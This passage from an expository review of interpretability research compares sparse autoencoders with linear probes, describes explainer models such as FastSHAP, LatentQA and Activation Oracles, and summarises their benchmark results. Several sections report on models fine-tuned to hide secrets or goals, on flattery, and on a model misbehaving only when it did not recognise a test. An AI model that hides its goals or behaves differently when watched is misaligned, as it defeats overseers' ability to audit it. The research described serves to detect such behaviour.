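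A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the final test. A single SAE feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data but was less reliable on the new disguises. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations on familiar data, and 0.048 lower on the final test. The SAE had therefore discarded information relevant to harmful intent. The probe on the original activations was already almost perfect, so SAEs could not have clearly won, but the researchers would have counted a close result as encouraging.

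SAEs did help the researchers repair the data. Only the harmless training set contained questions, and one of the SAE features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. The researchers doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Removing such cues also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. In March 2025, after this project and similar results elsewhere, the team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

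### Whether these were fair tests

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail the probing tests. The tests rely on the assumption that a classifier generalises better if it depends on a few understandable concepts, which could be false. Another commenter on the DeepMind results pointed out that a model might represent harm slightly differently from how the dataset defines it. A feature that matched the model's representation would then be worse at detecting harm as the dataset defines it, but might predict the model's behaviour better.

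These objections weaken the tests as evidence about faithfulness, but they do not make SAEs more useful for detecting harmful requests. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the features and remove those that a classifier should not use. He and his colleagues had done this to remove gender from a classifier of people's biographies, without needing examples labelled by gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Kantamneni's group tried a similar approach, with a language model choosing the relevant features. On two translated or altered datasets, this raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change of data had lowered it.

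Researchers have tried to improve SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better in ordinary conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports a larger improvement on AxBench, where SAEs steered models almost as well as LoRA when supervision was used to select and label features. This suggests that the original test underestimated SAEs, although LoRA scored well below prompting. Using supervision also removes part of the method's appeal, since an SAE is supposed to find concepts without labels.

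### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that in all the negative results, the researchers had named the concept in advance. Anyone who knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations, so a probe on the originals starts with an advantage. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding a concept that nobody has specified. Adebayo's participants were in this situation when they failed to reject a faulty classifier from heat maps alone.

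Their main example is a study led by Movva, one of the lead authors of the argument, on what makes people click on news headlines. The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the features that predict the number of clicks.
3. Name those features, which turns each one into a hypothesis.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting and other alternatives, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The SAE does not have to be reliable, because a researcher can label headlines for the proposed concept and test it directly. A feature that misses half the headlines about protests would be a poor detector of them, but it can still suggest protests as a hypothesis.

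Their second example comes from Anthropic's work in 2025, which used a close relative of SAEs. A language model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". After the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, so the model seemed to be planning the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the features. When the model added 36 and 59, they found one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for adding numbers near 40 and 50. Guessing these steps and building a dataset for them would have been hard.

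The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results. SAEs have also been compared with fewer strong methods for discovering unknown concepts. Linear probes found the same flaws in Kantamneni's datasets, and Marks notes that semantic search through training data worked well in an exercise where researchers had to find a model's hidden goal. Peng and colleagues do not rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and they cite some newer positive results.

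### Results from 2026

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more reason to treat features as suggestions. It tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. The test addresses the problem in the French-dog example, which is that an SAE can reconstruct its input well from the wrong parts. But synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations, so SAEs do not necessarily miss 91% of the features in a real model.

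Although SAE features can have clear names, training also does not reliably reproduce them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that features can duplicate or absorb one another. For example, an "animal" feature might not activate on texts about dogs because a more specific "dog" feature activates instead. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered much of the measured performance of one trained on 500 million, but reproducible features required more data. Two SAEs can therefore score similarly and still give an auditor different lists of concepts.

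Researchers still study the method. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies on language alone and found that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to judge how effective the method is. Researchers now use Kantamneni's 113 tasks to benchmark new designs, including those in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). The method can be applied widely, and it is best supported as a way to propose concepts that someone then checks by other means. The case for using it as a detector, a steering tool or a full inventory of a network's concepts is much weaker.

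### Concrete tasks or complete accounts

Disappointment with SAEs led Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind to propose a different way of judging interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, recommended that researchers choose a concrete task that tracks a larger goal, start with the simplest method that might work, such as prompting or a linear probe, and develop something more complex only if that fails. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activations, and concluded that it had learned more from testing methods on tasks.

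Their leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehavior in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. Nanda's team notes that it is hard to verify that such an intervention affects behavior only by removing the recognition.

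*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends trying to understand networks completely. It compares testing behavior to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger that exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Future systems may also differ greatly from present ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, while one we understand is more likely to carry over.

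The essay's evidence of progress concerns circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The OpenAI team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new, sparser networks to do this, and has not yet simplified the explanation of an existing network. The author also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

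One reader replied that complete understanding is unattainable, because a person cannot hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and any part left out might invalidate the answer. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by contrast, argues that judging interpretability by task scores favours methods that beat simple baselines, whether or not they produce understanding. Nanda's team had partly anticipated this objection. A task can itself test understanding, for instance if researchers have to find a goal that someone else has hidden in a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving people.

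The SAE results support the pragmatic approach for present-day detection and steering, where simple methods needed fewer resources and worked better. They are weaker evidence against seeking complete accounts, because an SAE is only one way to look for them. A mathematician commenting on the OpenAI essay raised the more basic concern that researchers might find a correct mechanism for every small region of the data and still have no single explanation that covers them all. Han's no-free-lunch theorem proves a limit of this kind for simple surrogate models, but it does not apply to circuits, which can be as complex as the network.

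## Language models trained to explain other models

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features, and someone still has to name them and work out which ones matter. Since 2024, researchers have tried to avoid this work by training a language model to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. Because the user can ask any question, one explainer could in principle identify which concept drove an output, what instruction the model is following or what information its outputs conceal. If its answers are true, such an explainer would be more general than any fixed formula.

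### FastSHAP, a network that outputs Shapley values

Researchers had already trained explainers to answer a single fixed question. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to output all the Shapley values for an input in one pass, whereas Kernel SHAP fits a new regression for every input.

Training on correct Shapley values would require calculating a huge number of them first. FastSHAP avoids this by minimising

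average of [ v(S) − v(nothing) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

over random inputs x and random sets of features S, drawn with Kernel SHAP's weights. Here v(S) is again the output with only the features in S present, φᵢ(x) is the explainer's score for feature *i*, and the sum runs over the features in S. The software can also add an equal amount to every score so that the total matches the change in output.

In the AND model at the input (1,1), either feature alone leaves the output at 0. If the explainer gives the features scores of 0.2 and 0.4, they fall 0.4 short of the required total of 1, so the software adds 0.2 to each. The resulting scores of 0.4 and 0.6 have a loss of (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26. The Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.5, have a loss of 0.25, the lowest possible for scores that add up to 1. Training therefore moves the explainer towards the Shapley values without using them as training examples.

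On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the fastest sampling method needed 200 to 500. But FastSHAP first needs a long training run, which took 694 minutes for one set of small photographs. It then produced 1,000 explanations in about two seconds. Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes for the same number, so FastSHAP saves time only after about 1,500 images. On another image dataset, it saves time after about 135.

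FastSHAP's training procedure works with any model, but each trained explainer fits only one model, one dataset and one definition of an "absent" input feature. A bank that replaces its credit model has to train a new explainer. FastSHAP also can only show how to divide the change in output among the input features.

### How LatentQA works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, let the user put the question in words. They built the explainer in four steps.

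1. Write an instruction that gives a language model some property, such as talking like a pirate.
2. Run the model on a conversation with that instruction and record its activations.
3. Have a commercial language model write questions and answers about the property. For example, the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" might be "Formal and professional".
4. Insert the activations into a second language model, usually a copy of the first, and fine-tune it to give the right answer to each question.

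Some training examples include only the activations from the user's message and the model's reply. The explainer then has to infer the instruction from its effect on the later text. Pan and colleagues compare the procedure to training a language model to answer questions about photographs, with activations in place of the photographs.

### Activation Oracles

LatentQA's training questions are mostly about instructions and personalities. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether more varied training would produce a general-purpose explainer, using about a million examples of three kinds.

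| Training task | Examples | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | A language model |
| Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true | 336,000 | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Predicting the text just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |

The oracle's prompt has a placeholder for each list of activations v. After the oracle's second layer, the software replaces the oracle's own activations h at that position with

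h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. If h has a length of 10 and v is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, the software adds (6, 8). The oracle can therefore take activations from any layer, or the difference between two models' activations, without any adjustment for their size. But the scaling also discards the size, so a slight difference between two models looks as strong as a large one.

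Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the activations of an ordinary language model, then used it on versions of that model fine-tuned to hide something. They compared it with "white-box" methods, which also read activations, and "black-box" methods, which only prompt the model.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Best white-box method |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% |
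| A hidden instruction that the model is following | 59% | 52% |
| The subject on which the model had learned to give bad advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The oracle also beat the white-box methods on a fourth task, identifying the gender a model assumed its user to be. The white-box methods used pipelines tuned by hand for each task, whereas the oracle needed only a suitable question. This is good evidence that one explainer can handle tasks unlike its training. But a black-box method did better on one of the three secret-keeping tasks by having the model continue a message that began with words such as "The secret is". The score of 2 out of 5 is also modest, because an answer could earn it by naming a subject such as medicine without saying that the advice was bad.

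Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training helped. When they added the training tasks one at a time, ten of the 12 combinations of model and test did best with all three tasks. In a separate comparison with 400,000 examples, a mixture that included text prediction beat one without it on most measures, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Training on LatentQA's questions alone was enough to match the white-box methods on the three secret-keeping tasks, within the margin of error. However, the results of this narrower training were sensitive to the learning rate. On the gender task, accuracy fell from 91% with the best learning rate to 65% with the second best.

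### Whether a model explains itself best

Labels and surrounding text do not reveal how a model reached its output. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, therefore took their training answers from existing interpretability methods. Their explainers learned to answer three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates this direction? The answers came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features.
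- How would the output change if some activations came from a different sentence? For instance, the model might complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Italy" if it received activations from a sentence about Rome.
- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint at the end? This is occlusion applied to text.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model to explain the unchanged original and compared this copy with an explainer made from a different model. The table shows how often each explainer gave exactly the right answer about Qwen3-8B, an open model.

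| Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but their results on the first kind of question suggest that an explainer needs activations similar to the target's, which a close relative also has. When the task was to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, and an older relative, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. On the hint questions, a copy of Qwen may also do well because it would choose the same answers as the original.

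Similar activations reduced the amount of training data needed. The copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training features. This reduction is valuable for feature descriptions, because the usual method has to run the model on many texts. It matters less for the hint questions, since anyone can delete the hint and run the model again.

### Answers that do not come from the activations

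An explainer can give a correct answer without learning anything about the target model. It may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that, or rely on general knowledge from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) presents several tests designed to detect this.

The simplest test is to take the activations away. On six kinds of factual question used in earlier work, such as naming a country's currency, an explainer trained with LatentQA had an average accuracy of 0.64. An ordinary copy of the same model, given the original text and no activations, also averaged 0.64. The average was again 0.64 when the questions were answered from text that another model had been trained to reconstruct from the activations. Good scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that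 the explainer reveals anything beyond the input.

For a stricter test, the researchers invented people, trained one model on facts about them, and gave the explainer activations from text about those people. The table shows the explainer's accuracy on three of the six facts.

| Facts | Model that learned them | Country | Favourite food | Favourite sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for someone with that name | Target | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
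| Shuffled among the people | Target | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Entirely made up | Target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Entirely made up | Explainer | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The score of 0.72 is weak evidence of faithful explanation because the explainer could guess a country from the name. When the facts were shuffled, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. In the last row, a faithful explainer would score zero, because the target had never seen the made-up facts. Some of the correct answers there may be lucky guesses, since each fact had at most ten possible answers, but even a lucky guess attributes to the target something it had never learned.

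Activation Oracles did somewhat better on a similar test. With shuffled facts, accuracy on the open models was about 5% without training and 14% with the full training mixture. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The low scores may partly reflect the target models, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no versions. The secret-word test gives stronger evidence of faithfulness, because the words appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. It suggests that oracles can sometimes report information that exists only inside the target model, although 79% of their answers in that test were wrong.

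Millicent Li and colleagues also suggest testing the explainer on inputs where it and the target would give different answers. If the explainer's answer changes to match the target's once it receives the target's activations, it is probably using them.

### Confidence and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when it has little evidence. As one remedy, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked for each secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% among the answers kept, but only 19.4% of cases passed. In 1,000 cases, this would keep about 183 of the 466 correct answers. An oracle could also repeat the same stereotype ten times, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

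*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on four oracles. Listing the possible secret words in advance and having the oracle score each one worked best. This method gave higher accuracy on every oracle, and its confidence scores were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, an auditor who can list the possible answers no longer needs an explainer that accepts open questions.

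Another problem is that some oracles answer "no" to almost every yes-or-no question. On one test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet when Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", the AUC was 0.83. The probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the plain answers, which are what make oracles easy to use.

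An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles' blind spots for particular concepts and distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can put into words. If an oracle answers that a model has no hidden goal, an auditor can't treat that answer as evidence that there is none.

### New questions, new models and new fields

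Asking an oracle a new question takes very little effort. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle trained with the original recipe to ask whether a model believed it was under evaluation or in deployment. The researchers still had to adapt the procedure. The oracle might favour whichever option came last, so they asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

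An oracle also works on fine-tuned versions of its target without further training, but moving it to another family of models is much harder. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained an explainer based on Ministral, a model from the company Mistral, to read Llama's activations, its average accuracy on the six kinds of factual question was only 0.08. Belinda Li and colleagues had more success with Qwen, which scored 70.3 on describing new features of Llama-3.1-8B. But on another measure, using Llama's full activations, Qwen scored 21.1, compared with 49.7 for a copy of Llama itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalisation of the learned mapping as one of LatentQA's technical challenges. In practice, each family of models needs its own oracle, although training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took only about 10 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

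Getting good training answers may be a bigger obstacle. Bauer and colleagues found that many of LatentQA's questions were hard to answer from activations, which may have taught the oracle to guess. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be one that the text of the first part didn't answer, but that the model's activations on that text might. Replacing LatentQA's questions with these questions raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes, such as reading five layers at once, brought it to 0.435. They describe the oracle as less vague and easier to use, but call its gains in capability marginal.

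An explainer model trained on answers from other interpretability methods can learn those methods' mistakes. Belinda Li's explainers scored slightly higher than the automatic labels they learned from, 45.1 against 43.3, on a test of how well a description predicts a feature's activations. Learning from many examples can average out random errors in the labels, but probably not consistent ones. Bauer and colleagues are more hopeful about Natural Language Autoencoders, a 2026 method that learns to describe activations in words without answers from other methods.

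All these language-model explainers were tested on other language models. An oracle for a DNA network or a mammography network would need a way to convert unfamiliar activations into a form it can read, and a large set of reliable answers about them to train on. FastSHAP worked on tables and photographs because it calculates its training signal from the outputs of the model it explains.

### What an opaque explainer is useful for

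The training lets each explainer answer a wide range of questions, but it does not make the explainer itself easier to understand. Karvonen and colleagues call their method "black-box interpretability" because an oracle gives an answer without showing how it got there. An analyst can check FastSHAP's scores against those of a slow, accurate estimator on a few inputs, but has no such direct check for an oracle's claim that a model wants to deceive its users. Belinda Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases, people must always validate the answers with more rigorous techniques, such as experiments on the model.

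There is little evidence that oracles are useful. In the closest test, an AI agent based on GPT-5 used the oracle's descriptions to search for models trained to give bad advice. It did slightly better than agents that could only talk to the models, and about as well as one with an older white-box tool. None of these studies measured whether an oracle helped people audit a model.

For narrower questions, simpler methods often suffice. Karvonen and colleagues found that prompting was already good at detecting made-up facts in a model's answers. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle further on specific tasks, but it consistently failed to beat linear probes, the simple classifiers that also outperformed sparse autoencoders. Bauer and colleagues think oracles are best for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. On that question, the original oracle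 scored 2.10 out of 5 when it could read the last 50 tokens and 1.26 when it could read only the last token. The higher score was better than the same model's score when it was simply asked the question with the full text.

Most of these tests also use models that researchers trained to have a secret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the way researchers train such a model strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can read it. An oracle that finds a planted secret word may therefore do much worse on a model that picked up a hidden habit during ordinary training.
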